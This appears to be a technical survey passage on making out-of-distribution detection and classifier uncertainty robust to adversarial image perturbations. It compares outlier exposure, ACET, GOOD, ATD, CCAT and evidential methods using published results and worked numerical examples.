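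The effectiveness of adversarially training the extra class still depends on which outliers the class contains. When Sehwag and colleagues used ImageNet pictures as outliers, the protection carried over only partly to other photographs.

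## Training for low confidence on outliers

A developer who has collected outliers can also train on them without adding a class. The network keeps its K outputs, and training pushes its predictions on outliers towards equal probabilities, so that an ordinary confidence threshold rejects them. This works well on unaltered outliers but fails almost completely on altered ones, unless training also covers the small changes an attacker could make to each outlier.

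### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, gave the method its name. They add a second term to the usual training loss:

average over genuine inputs of −log p_y(x) + λ · average over outliers of −(1/K) · (log p₁(x′) + … + log p_K(x′))

The second term is the cross-entropy between equal target probabilities and the network's output, and λ sets its weight. With ten classes, each target is 0.1. The outlier loss is lowest, at ln 10 or about 2.30, when the network gives every class 0.1. If the network gives a picture of a mushroom 0.91 for frog and 0.01 for each of the other nine classes, the loss is 4.15. The gradient of this loss with respect to each logit is the class's probability minus 0.1, which is 0.81 for frog and −0.09 for each of the others, so a training step lowers the frog logit and raises the rest.

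Hendrycks and colleagues took image classifiers that were already accurate and trained most of them for ten more passes through the data, with λ = 0.5. For the house-number and CIFAR classifiers, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, with the CIFAR images removed. For the other two classifiers, they came from a large version of ImageNet. The test outliers came from different collections. The table shows the share of genuine inputs each detector rejected when its threshold was strict enough to catch 95% of outliers.

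| Genuine data | Genuine inputs rejected, before | Genuine inputs rejected, after | AUROC, before | AUROC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |

The benefit carried over to some very different outliers. The house-number classifier was trained with only natural pictures as outliers, but it also learned to reject emojis and letters from street signs. Variety in the training outliers seems to matter a great deal. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise instead, the network quickly memorised the noise and became no better at detecting other outliers.

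The method also worsens performance on genuine inputs that look unusual. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* compared two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with outlier exposure. That network was better at detecting most kinds of unfamiliar objects but generalised less well to familiar objects whose appearance had changed.

### Searching around each outlier

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, describe an attack on such a network. Their CIFAR-10 classifier, trained with outlier exposure, labelled a photograph of a chimpanzee as a dog with only 15% confidence. Changing each pixel value by at most 0.01 of the brightness range (about 2.6/255) raised that confidence to 100%.

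Outlier exposure cannot correct this because it trains the network only on the unaltered picture. The network's confidence on that picture is 15%, or −1.90 on a log scale. This is already close to the minimum of −2.30 for ten classes, so training can lower it only slightly. On the altered picture, the log confidence is 0, the worst possible value.

Hein and colleagues had met the same problem with a similar method. They trained networks to have low confidence on noise images and found that the networks were still highly confident about other images close to the noise. Their solution, *adversarial confidence enhancing training* (ACET), searches around each outlier z for the neighbour u that gets the highest confidence. The search starts at z and repeats the step

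u_next = Π( u + α · sign(gradient of log max_k p_k at u) )

where Π again pulls the image back within the perturbation budget and the valid pixel range. This is PGD with a different goal. The attacker no longer needs a particular label and will take whichever class is easiest to make confident. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the confidence at u instead of at z:

average of −log p_y(x) + λ · average of max over u within ε of z of log max_k p_k(u)

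Hein and colleagues trained with 40 steps of 0.0075, just enough to reach the edge of their budget of 0.3 of the brightness range, and tested with 200 steps. That budget is almost ten times the usual 8/255, but it was safe here because noise altered that much still looks like noise. If the outliers and the classifier's normal inputs are both photographs, a change that large could turn an outlier into a picture that belongs to a known class, and training would then teach the network to be unsure about genuine inputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues, who used photographs as outliers throughout, kept the ACET budget of 0.3 for handwritten digits but used 0.03 for house numbers and 0.01 for CIFAR-10.

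*ATOM* (2020) adds a way of choosing the outliers. Most pictures drawn at random from a large pool are easy to reject, so training on them leaves the boundary between accepted and rejected inputs loose. ATOM selects the pictures closest to the boundary and trains on altered versions of them, which leaves the boundary far enough from the outliers that a small change cannot get one accepted. It trains the classifier to put outliers in a rejection class instead of giving all classes equal probability.

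ACET and ATOM alter only the outliers. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, the study in which changes of 1/255 to CIFAR images caused outlier detectors to miss them, proposed ALOE, which alters both outliers and genuine images. For each genuine image, ALOE searches for the change that most increases the loss on the correct label. For each outlier, it searches for the change that moves the output farthest from equal probabilities. The network then trains on both sets of altered inputs.

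### Certified bounds

A network that withstands every attack tried may still be confident on some input near an outlier, because attacks search for such inputs and can miss them. Bitterwolf and colleagues' method, GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection), computes an upper bound on the network's confidence on any input within a given distance of an outlier.

The calculation, called *interval bound propagation*, tracks the lowest and highest possible values of every unit in the network. It begins with the pixels, each of which can lie within ε of its original value. Suppose a unit in the next layer computes 2a − 3b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The unit's highest value uses the highest a and the lowest b, giving 2 · 0.6 − 3 · 0.1 = 0.9. Its lowest value is 2 · 0.4 − 3 · 0.3 = −0.1, which a ReLU turns into 0. The unit's output therefore lies between 0 and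 0.9, and the calculation passes that interval to the next layer.

At the last layer, this gives an upper limit d_kl on how far logit k can exceed logit l. Softmax depends only on such differences, so the confidence anywhere in the neighbourhood is at most

max over k of 1 / (e^(−d_k1) + … + e^(−d_kK))

where d_kk = 0. If no logit in a ten-class network can exceed another by more than 1, the confidence cannot be higher than 1 / (1 + 9e^(−1)), or 23%. If the limit is 5, the ceiling is 94%, which is hardly useful. For the chimpanzee photograph, one of the GOOD networks has a guaranteed ceiling of 22.7%.

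The ceiling is never too low, but it can be much too high. Interval arithmetic treats the inputs to a unit as if they varied independently. If a and b both depend on the same pixel and always rise together, the highest a can't occur with the lowest b, yet the calculation allows for that combination. These errors build up from layer to layer, and unless a network is trained to keep the ceiling low, it is close to 100% and therefore useless to the developer. GOOD therefore includes the bound in the training loss. The bound can initially be several orders of magnitude larger than the ordinary loss, so Bitterwolf and colleagues minimise a logarithm of it and increase ε gradually during training.

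Requiring a low confidence ceiling for every outlier caused problems on CIFAR-10, because even the filtered Tiny Images collection contains pictures of the known classes. A network can keep a low ceiling around a photograph of a cat only by becoming less confident about cats. GOOD80 therefore requires a low ceiling only for the 80% of outliers in each batch with the lowest ceilings, and just low confidence on the rest, while GOOD100 requires a low ceiling for all of them.

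The table shows results for CIFAR-10 networks with CIFAR-100 photographs as test outliers and a budget of 0.01. The last column gives the AUROC when each outlier's confidence is replaced with its ceiling, which is the lowest AUROC that any attack on the outliers within the budget could cause.

| Training | Accuracy on genuine images | AUROC, unaltered outliers | AUROC, altered outliers | Guaranteed AUROC |
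|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.1% | 84.3% | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| ACET | 89.3% | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| GOOD80 | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| GOOD100 | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

Under attack, outlier exposure did no better than standard training. ACET did best, but its 74.5% may be too high. Bitterwolf and colleagues found these networks hard to attack properly because all the units in a layer can switch off around an outlier, leaving no gradient to follow. They needed several restarts and had to use altered images from other networks, and they warn that a better attack might still lower some of the figures. GOOD's guarantee of 42.3% does not depend on the attack, but it is worse than guessing. It proves that GOOD80 does better in the worst case than outlier exposure, but not that it is good enough to use.

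GOOD worsens the detection of unaltered outliers but hardly affects accuracy. GOOD100's AUROC on these outliers was more than 14 percentage points lower than with standard training, while its accuracy was the same. Certified training that protects the labels of genuine inputs reduces accuracy much more. Bitterwolf and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 accuracy of 71.2% for interval training at a budget of 2/255. The difference is plausible because a network can satisfy the bound around an outlier with a flat output, whereas around a genuine input it has to keep the right class ahead of all the others.

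The strength of the guarantee depends on how closely the outliers resemble the genuine data. For a house-number classifier with a budget of 0.03, GOOD100 guaranteed an AUROC of at least 97.3% on three collections of photographs. For a handwritten-digit classifier with a budget of 0.3, it guaranteed only 3.3% on handwritten letters. That classifier was trained without any letters, but it still separated unaltered letters from digits with an AUROC of 99.0%.

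A guarantee also holds only within its radius. The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.01 is about a third of the standard 8/255, and an attacker who prints a fake road sign has no reason to stay within either limit. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that useful ceilings on confidence extended to somewhat larger radii than they had trained for, but a developer can calculate these ceilings only around outliers they already have. When an altered outlier arrives, the developer doesn't know what the original looked like or how much the attacker changed it.

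### Attacking genuine inputs and outliers together

An attacker can also alter genuine inputs so that the detector rejects them. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, tested detectors under attacks on genuine inputs, on outliers and on both at once. They used PGD with a budget of 8/255 to attack the detector's score, and averaged the AUROC over eight collections of outliers. The genuine data in the table is CIFAR-10.

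| Method | No attack | Genuine inputs attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, confidence | 73.5% | 46.2% | 44.2% | 17.4% |
| HAT, OpenMax score | 82.1% | 61.3% | 64.8% | 41.5% |
| ALOE, confidence | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| ATOM | 98.3% | 15.6% | 44.7% | 6.7% |
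| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

HAT is a form of adversarial training that loses less accuracy on unaltered images. OpenMax is a score based on a model of each class's typical logits. ATD is the team's own method.

Attacking both groups matters because a detector applies the same threshold to every input. Suppose a genuine input scores 0.9, an outlier scores 0.3, and an attack can move either score by 0.35. If only the genuine input is attacked, its score drops to 0.55, still above the outlier's 0.3. If only the outlier is attacked, its score rises to 0.65, still below 0.9. The detector looks safe in either test alone. But when both are attacked, the outlier scores 0.65 and the genuine input 0.55, so any threshold low enough to accept the genuine input also accepts the outlier. A developer who wants to accept altered photographs of known objects and reject altered pictures of anything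 else needs genuine inputs to score higher than outliers even when both are attacked.

A narrower test can be misleading. ATOM had the second-best score in the table without an attack, but its AUROC fell to 15.6% when an attacker altered genuine inputs, which its training had never done. In 2026, Stoica and colleagues reported that ODIN and PRO, two detectors that are added after training and perturb an input before scoring it, also defend against attacks in only one direction.

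Earlier tests had missed such failures partly because they used small budgets and partly because they attacked the classifier's labels instead of its detection score. OSAD, a defence that trains the network to reconstruct the clean image from an altered one, had been tested only against attacks on its labels, under which its detection AUROC was 81.3%. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the detection score, the AUROC was 54.4%.

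ATD (*adversarially trained discriminator*) separates labelling from detection. A network already trained with HAT turns each image into features. A second network, the discriminator, uses those features to estimate whether the image is genuine. A third network, the generator, produces artificial features intended to fool the discriminator, which gives the discriminator a wider range of outliers than any collected set. During training, the researchers attack the genuine images and a set of real outliers, which are photographs of food. They don't attack the generated features, because doing so made the results worse.

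ATD needs HAT's features. With features from a standard network instead, its AUROC with both groups attacked fell from 69.3% to 2.9%. On CIFAR-100, the harder dataset, ATD reached 55.3% with both groups attacked, which was well above the best earlier method's 36.3% but only slightly better than guessing.

### Labels and outliers in one objective

ALOE combines both searches in one loss, which trains a single network towards two goals that may conflict. The network has to stay confident in "cat" when an attacker alters a photograph of a cat within the budget. It also has to keep all ten probabilities equal when the attacker does the same to a photograph of a leopard, which is not one of the CIFAR-10 classes. The more similar the two photographs are, the less room there is between them for the output to change.

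Azizmalayeri and colleagues illustrated the conflict with points in a plane. When they attacked only the outliers in training, the boundary tightened around the genuine points, so a small change could push a genuine point outside it. Attacking only the genuine points moved the boundary outwards, which makes it easier for an altered outlier to get inside.

In the University of Szeged doctoral thesis *Applications of Adversarial Robustness Analysis in Machine Learning*, Megyeri (2023) looked for the same conflict in real networks and found less of it than expected. On MNIST, adversarial training alone labelled 92.4% of altered digits correctly. With the outlier term added, the figure was between 91.4% and 92.8%, depending on the outliers and the form of the term. On CIFAR-10, with Tiny Images as outliers, training towards equal probabilities improved the labelling of altered genuine images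 on every network design tested. Megyeri concludes that adding the term is always safe, but two small datasets are limited evidence for such a strong conclusion.

Detection also improved, most when both groups were attacked. For a 52-layer CIFAR-10 network, the outlier term raised the AUROC from 89% to 95% without an attack, from 72% to 84% with the outliers attacked, and from 43% to 65% with both groups attacked. These figures are averages over 13 sets of outliers, with an attack budget of 8/255. Training with a rejection class gave similar detection, but training for equal probabilities worked better for labelling altered genuine images.

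Megyeri got better results from this kind of training than Azizmalayeri and colleagues, who measured 28.7% for ALOE with both groups attacked. The two used different test outliers, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the choice of score may explain part of the gap. Training towards equal probabilities shapes all K outputs, whereas a threshold on confidence uses only the largest one. Megyeri argues that a detector should use the quantity that training controlled, here the cross-entropy between equal probabilities and the output. Hendrycks and colleagues did not do this in their main tests, and nor did the team behind RATIO, a method much like ALOE. When Megyeri changed only the score in two published RATIO networks, the AUROC with both groups attacked rose from 68.6% to 72.7% for one and from 70.8% to 75.2% for the other.

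The same mismatch can make an attack look weak. One of Megyeri's networks had no outlier training. When the attack targeted the highest probability but the detector used the cross-entropy score, this network had an AUROC of 66%, about the same as the network with outlier training. When the attack and the detector both used the cross-entropy score, its AUROC was 43%. Megyeri criticises several earlier evaluations for this kind of mismatch. Sehwag and colleagues, for example, aimed altered outliers at a random known class instead of attacking the probability of the rejection class.

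### Outliers unlike the training collection

Averages over many outliers also hide large differences. Megyeri broke the results down by collection and by class, and the table shows this breakdown for the 52-layer CIFAR-10 network with both groups attacked.

| Outliers used in training | AUROC, Tiny Images | AUROC, smoothed noise | AUROC, uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 47% | 25% |
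| Smoothed noise | 29% | 99% | 25% |
| Tiny Images | 68% | 54% | 98% |

Hein and colleagues used the same kind of smoothed noise for ACET. Training on it made the network almost perfect at rejecting smoothed noise but no better at rejecting photographs or even other kinds of noise. Training on photographs worked better, but the network was still close to chance at rejecting smoothed noise.

For CIFAR-100 photographs, the result depended on how similar the objects were to a known class. Flowers, food containers and household electrical devices were fairly easy to reject, with an AUROC of 70% or more. Large carnivores and small mammals stayed close to 50%, whichever network, score or training outliers Megyeri tried. The networks often gave them plausible labels, such as cat, dog or deer. Some classes were still mislabelled within groups that were easy to reject overall. For example, mushrooms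 were often labelled as frogs and babies as dogs. An attacker who can choose the starting picture would choose one of these.

### Training without outliers

If the choice of outliers limits the defence, one option is to train without them. In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Chang and Chen (2025) train only on genuine images and altered versions of them. Their method, SaGD, arranges the features so that images of the same class lie close together, rather than aiming for low confidence. It rejects an input whose features are too far from those of the training images.

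SaGD arranges the features in two curved spaces at once, one spherical and one hyperbolic. Hyperbolic space suits data with a branching structure. Adversarial training tends to produce a loss that rises steeply when the weights change slightly, which makes good weights hard to find. SaGD addresses this with "sharpness-aware" training. At each step, it first moves the weights a short way in the direction that increases the loss most, measures the gradient there, and uses that gradient for the update. This favours weights for which the loss stays low when they change slightly.

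The tests covered unaltered images and five attacks with a budget of 8/255 on both groups. The table gives averages over all six conditions and six outlier collections.

| Method | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 56.13% | 79.08% | 76.82% | 80.12% |
| ATD | 42.59% | 87.36% | 67.58% | 77.41% |
| SaGD | 27.68% | 94.83% | 49.87% | 87.59% |

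Most of the gain came from training on altered images. Without them, SaGD's average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 73.35%, while removing the sharpness-aware step raised it only to 32.35%. The attack used in training also mattered. SaGD trains with Jitter, which adds noise to its objective and scales the change down once the label has flipped. When Li and colleagues trained with PGD instead, the average FPR95 was 78.65%.

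There are good reasons to doubt that SaGD is as strong as these figures suggest. Li and colleagues took their attacks from a standard toolbox for fooling classifiers, and they describe none that targets the distance score. They also tested AutoAttack and a version of PGD with up to 1,000 steps, which they call adaptive, but only because it adjusts its step size. On CIFAR-100, SaGD accepted fewer outliers under PGD (48.31%) than with no attack (50.89%), whereas an attack on the detector should have raised that rate. Azizmalayeri and colleagues had reduced ATOM's AUROC to 6.7% on CIFAR-10 by attacking its score, but in these tests it reached 72.56% under PGD. The outliers were different, but such a large gap suggests that the attack used here was much weaker.

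### Altered genuine inputs with wrong labels

Training for low confidence on outliers does little to protect against altered genuine inputs, such as a photograph of a cat that an attacker has changed so that the classifier labels it a truck. Hein and colleagues found that ACET lowered confidence on such inputs in some cases, but its loss doesn't require this. GOOD's ceiling on confidence applies only around outliers. ALOE and ATD train the detector to accept altered genuine inputs, on the assumption that the classifier will label them correctly.

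A classifier trained to give low confidence on outliers often still accepts genuine inputs that have been altered to make it mislabel them. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues altered genuine CIFAR-10 images to attack ATD's labels, 62.2% of the labels were still right. The detection AUROC under the same attack was 91.8%, compared with 94.3% for unaltered images, so the detector still scored the altered images much like unaltered ones. A threshold that accepts most genuine inputs would therefore probably have accepted most of the mislabelled images.

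## Training uncertainty that holds when genuine inputs are altered

A classifier can avoid accepting a wrong label for an altered photograph of a cat by still answering "cat" or by becoming unsure enough to reject the photograph. Adversarial training aims only for the correct answer. Several methods also train the classifier's uncertainty on altered genuine inputs, so that it rejects more of those it would mislabel. Their apparent success depends heavily on whether the test attack tries to make the classifier confident in the wrong label.

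### Adversarial training

Ordinary training lowers the loss on each training input x with label y. Adversarial training lowers the highest loss that an attacker can cause within the perturbation budget ε:

minimise over the weights: average of max over δ within ε of loss(x + δ, y)

Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large neural network, so each training step runs PGD on a batch of images and then uses the altered images to update the weights. A common variant leaves half of each batch unaltered, which improves accuracy on ordinary images but usually makes the network easier to attack.

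Adversarial training keeps the label y the same however much the attacker changes the image, so the network learns to be fully confident in "cat" even at the largest change allowed in training. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, argue that a network can't extend this behaviour sensibly to larger changes. They trained a handwritten-digit network against changes of up to 0.3 of the brightness range and let it reject inputs with low confidence. Its error rate under attack was 1.7% with changes of up to 0.3 and 100% with changes of up to 0.4.

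A large perturbation budget can also allow an input from one class to be turned into an input from another. Suppose a dataset consists of copies of two inputs from different classes, one making up 70% of the data and the other 30%, and the distance between them equals the budget. Adversarial training then trains the classifier to give both labels at both points. The classifier does best by giving both points the more common label, which is wrong 30% of the time.

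### Fading the label as the change grows

Stutz and colleagues' method, CCAT, changes the label that the network learns for an altered image. The target is a mixture of the correct label and equal probabilities for all K classes:

target = λ · (correct label) + (1 − λ) · (1/K for every class)

λ = (1 − min(1, size of the change / ε))^ρ

The size of a change is the most that any pixel value changes, and ρ, set to 10, controls how quickly the target probabilities become uniform as the change grows. With ten classes, the correct class has a target probability of 1 on an unaltered image. After a change of a twentieth of the budget the target is 0.64, after a tenth it is 0.41, and after half it is 0.10, the same as for every other class. The network should therefore give all classes about the same probability well before the edge of the budget, which makes it less likely to become confident again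 beyond it. In the two-input example, CCAT can label everything correctly because the altered copies no longer push the network towards the wrong class.

The steep fade also helps explain how Chen and colleagues could get CCAT to reject nearly every digit by making changes of at most 0.02. With a budget of 0.3, a change of 0.02 lowers the target confidence to 0.55.

CCAT needs a different attack as well. The usual one lowers the correct label's probability. CCAT's attack instead raises confidence, as ACET's does around outliers, but counts only the wrong classes:

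maximise over δ within ε: max over k ≠ y of p_k(x + δ)

The two attacks can select different images. Suppose a classifier assigns one altered image a probability of 0.04 for the correct class and 0.48 for each of two wrong classes. It assigns another image 0.08 for the correct class and 0.90 for one wrong class. The usual attack selects the first image because its loss is higher, at 3.22 against 2.53. But with a confidence threshold of 0.6, the classifier rejects the first image and accepts the second with the wrong label.

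### CCAT against attacks it was not trained on

Stutz and colleagues trained CCAT only with L∞ limits, which cap the change to each pixel value. They then tested it with L2 limits on the square root of the sum of squared changes, L1 limits on the sum of absolute changes, and L0 limits on the number of changed pixels. They also tried an attack that could repaint a border two or three pixels wide.

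The evaluation combined several attacks with up to 50 random restarts and, for each test image, kept the most confident wrong label that any attack produced. The confidence threshold accepted 99% of the correctly labelled, unaltered images. The table gives the percentage error rate among images with at least one accepted version. "AT" is adversarial training with half of each batch unaltered.

| Limit on the attack | Digits, AT | Digits, CCAT | House numbers, AT | House numbers, CCAT | CIFAR-10, AT | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
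|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, as in training | 1.7 | 7.4 | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| L∞, larger | 100.0 | 11.9 | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| L2 | 81.5 | 0.3 | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| L1 | 24.6 | 1.8 | 99.5 | 31.7 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
| L0 | 23.9 | 14.8 | 73.6 | 3.5 | 74.4 | 23.0 |
| Border only | 73.7 | 0.2 | 33.6 | 3.7 | 78.7 | 66.1 |

CCAT did better against almost every unfamiliar attack, although on CIFAR-10 it barely helped against the larger L∞ changes. It also rejected every fooling input made by optimising random noise, whereas adversarial training accepted 75% to 100% of them. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, its error rate without rejection was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for adversarial training and 8.3% for ordinary training.

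Some of the error rates in the table are too low, because the L2 attacks must have missed many errors that they could have caused. A house-number or CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Changing each by 0.03, the L∞ budget used in training, gives an L2 change of at most 0.03 · √3072, or about 1.66. The L2 limit in these tests was 2, so the L2 attacker could use every alteration that the L∞ attacker used. CCAT's L2 error rate should therefore be about as high as its L∞ error rate, or higher. Instead, the L2 rate was 29.0% on house numbers and 52.2% on CIFAR-10, while the L∞ rate was 39.1% and 68.4%.

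CCAT is hard to attack well. On house numbers, the best single attack run caused errors on 23.6% of images, while all the runs together caused errors on 39.1%. Against adversarial training, one run reached 52.1% and all the runs together reached 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues had to improve PGD by keeping a step only if it raised the confidence and reducing the step size otherwise. They also ran it for 1,000 steps, though 200 were enough against adversarial training. In a later, harsher test on handwritten digits at a budget of 0.4, Chen and colleagues measured a robust error with rejection of 24.5%, compared with the 11.9% that Stutz and colleagues had measured. However, Chen and colleagues trained their own network and counted errors slightly differently.

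### A separate rejection function

CCAT uses confidence both to choose a label and to decide whether to reject. *ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) trains a second function, r, for the rejection decision. It starts with two classes, written +1 and −1. The sign of f(x) gives the label, and the classifier rejects x when r(x) is zero or less. The penalties are those of Chow's rule, with c for a rejection. c must be below one half, because guessing between two classes gives an average penalty of one half.

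ATRO trains both functions to minimise the highest cost that an attacker can cause within the budget. Since this cost jumps from one value to another, it has no useful gradient, so Kato and colleagues replace it with a smoother upper bound:

max( 1 + (α/2) · (r(x) − y · f(x)), c · (1 − β · r(x)), 0 )

Suppose α = β = 1 and c = 0.2, and the classifier would mislabel an altered input, with y · f(x) = −1. The loss is 2.5 if the classifier accepts the input with r(x) = 2 and 0.6 if it rejects the input with r(x) = −2, so training lowers r(x). For an input the classifier would label correctly, with y · f(x) = 3, the loss is 0 at r(x) = 1 and 0.6 at r(x) = −2, so training keeps r(x) high.

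A separate rejection function r can reject inputs that no threshold on f would reject. But it also gives the attacker a second target, so ATRO's training attack has to consider r and f together. If r is a weighted sum of pixel values, the attacker can lower it by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Kato and colleagues use this to bound the loss on new data for linear models. They have no such bound for neural networks, and extending the method to more than two classes takes additional heuristics.

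ATRO encourages tolerance of small, harmless changes, while CCAT gives up some of that tolerance to protect against larger or unfamiliar ones. Under ATRO, the loss for a slightly altered image of a cat is zero if the classifier accepts it and labels it correctly, and c if it rejects it. CCAT's target for the same image may already be close to equal probabilities for all classes.

### Evidence counts

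Softmax probabilities can't show that the evidence for every class is weak. *Evidential deep learning* instead makes the network output an evidence count for each class, which can be zero or more. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, describe the standard form. With evidence e_k for class k,

α_k = e_k + 1

S = α₁ + … + α_K

p_k = α_k / S

vacuity = K / S

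The values α₁ to α_K define a *Dirichlet distribution*, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Its average is the set p₁ to p_K. The larger its *strength*, the total S, the more the distribution concentrates near that average. *Vacuity* measures how little evidence there is, and equals 1 when there is none. Here are some examples with three classes.

| Evidence | Strength | Highest probability | Vacuity |
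|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 3 | 0.333 | 1 |
| (9, 9, 0) | 21 | 0.476 | 0.143 |
| (18, 0, 0) | 21 | 0.905 | 0.143 |
| (0, 18, 0) | 21 | 0.905 | 0.143 |

Vacuity separates the first row from the others, and the highest probability separates conflicting evidence from evidence for one class. But suppose the first class is correct, and an attacker alters an input so that its evidence moves from (18, 0, 0) to (0, 18, 0). The strength, highest probability and vacuity stay the same, as does the entropy of the probabilities, another common measure of uncertainty, which is 0.38 in both cases. The classifier is now wrong, and any threshold on these measures that accepted the original input also accepts the altered one.

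The usual loss, log S − log α_y, equals −log p_y. It is 0.10 for the original evidence and 3.04 for the moved evidence, so it would penalise the error heavily if the altered input were in the training set. But ordinary evidential training doesn't include such inputs. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* cites *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2021) for the finding that evidential classifiers, like conventional ones, can make overconfident errors under attack.

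### Penalising evidence for wrong classes

Evidential training often adds a penalty on evidence for any class except the correct one. Pandey and colleagues tested this penalty on a network trained on CIFAR-100, using an attack that takes a single gradient step. Without the penalty, accuracy fell as the attack grew stronger but vacuity stayed low, so it gave little indication of the errors. A larger penalty raised vacuity on the altered images but also lowered accuracy.

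The loss of accuracy comes from how the network turns logits into evidence. If it uses a ReLU, every negative logit becomes zero evidence, and small changes to that logit have no effect. A training image whose logits are all negative therefore produces no gradient. With other functions, such as the exponential, the gradient shrinks towards zero as the evidence does. A strong penalty leaves more training images with little or no evidence, so the network learns little or nothing from them. In one CIFAR-100 comparison, a strong penalty reduced accuracy to 34.3%, and the network gave many test images nearly equal probabilities across the classes.

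Pandey and colleagues add a term that acts when the correct class has a negative logit o_y:

−vacuity · o_y

With no evidence, vacuity is 1 and the term pushes the correct logit up at full strength, then weakens as evidence accumulates. With the strong penalty, this kept accuracy at about 70%. It also allowed adversarial training to work on evidential networks that had otherwise learned very little from altered images. The training used single-step alterations, which are weaker than PGD, and the attack targeted the label rather than vacuity. An attacker can move evidence from one class to another without raising vacuity.

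*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) applies evidential learning to a separate attack detector instead. The detector makes slightly changed copies of an image, for example by flipping or compressing it, and measures how much the classifier's labels and internal features vary between them. An evidential classifier then uses five such measures to sort images into clean ones and five kinds of attack. The detector reached an AUROC of 92.1% on Tiny ImageNet, but it was tested on the same kinds of attack it had been trained to recognise, which is much easier than detecting a new kind.

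### Ensembles and Bayesian methods

An ensemble estimates uncertainty by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree. Bayesian methods learn a distribution over a network's weights and compare the outputs of several samples from it. Monte Carlo dropout approximates this with less computation by switching off random units at test time and comparing the results. All of these need several network runs per input, whereas an evidential network needs one.

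Disagreement reveals an attack only if the attack fails on some of the networks. Earlier results give little reason to expect that. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images that fooled the average of three networks, and Crawford and colleagues found that alterations of up to 8/255 nearly always shifted the output of other networks with the same design. An attacker with access to an ensemble can also follow the gradient of its average output. If every member then gives "truck" a probability of 0.9, the average is 0.9 and the disagreement is zero. Averaging still makes attacks harder, as it did when Fort combined two detectors. Bayesian samples probably offer less protection than separately trained networks, because the samples tend to be more alike.

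### More correct labels, worse ranking of errors

Adversarial training can reduce errors but leave the remaining ones hard to reject. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* compares several existing methods and a new one, EV-AT, on this point. The team trained models with each method, using the same network designs, four ways of varying the training images, and three random seeds. The main attack was AutoAttack, with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

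Existing methods besides plain adversarial training include TRADES, which trains on unaltered images and penalises changes in the output when those images are altered. TRADES-AWP also disturbs the network's weights during training, so that the network learns weights that still work after small changes. IKL-AT measures the change in output differently, and TRADES-EMFF adds evidential outputs.

The table shows results for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with the simplest variation of the training images. The AUROC here compares correctly labelled inputs with mislabelled ones. The AUGRC is in per cent, and the last two columns use Traub and colleagues' formula to split it into the part that would remain with perfect ranking and the part caused by ranking mistakes.

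| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | AUGRC | Part due to number of errors | Part due to ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 51.63% | 97.49% | 12.32 | 11.70 | 0.63 |
| TRADES-AWP | 55.85% | 93.88% | 11.26 | 9.75 | 1.51 |
| IKL-AT | 56.18% | 93.21% | 11.27 | 9.60 | 1.67 |
| EV-AT | 55.38% | 96.98% | 10.70 | 9.95 | 0.75 |

Averaged over unaltered and attacked images and all four variations, IKL-AT was more accurate than plain adversarial training (69.90% against 68.05%), but its AUGRC was slightly worse (8.00 against 7.85). The part of its AUGRC due to ranking was more than twice as large.

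If a developer can tolerate only a few accepted errors, poor ranking forces them to reject many inputs that the network labels correctly. At a selective risk of 5% under AutoAttack, TRADES-AWP could accept 26% of inputs, IKL-AT 23% and TRADES-EMFF 18%. These networks labelled 50% to 55% of the altered images correctly, so with perfect ranking they could have accepted 52% to 58% at the same risk.

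### Aligning the evidence

EV-AT tries to keep the whole evidence vector stable. For each training image, it works as follows:

1. Compute the evidence for the unaltered image, and from it the values η_k = log α_k.
2. Run PGD to find the alteration that changes these values most, whether or not the label changes.
3. Update the weights to lower the evidential loss on the unaltered image plus β times the difference between the two sets of values.

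The second term is the *alignment term*. Comparing only the strengths would miss the attack that moves evidence from (18, 0, 0) to (0, 18, 0), because both strengths are 21. In log form, the values move from (2.94, 0, 0) to (0, 2.94, 0), so the alignment term registers a large change.

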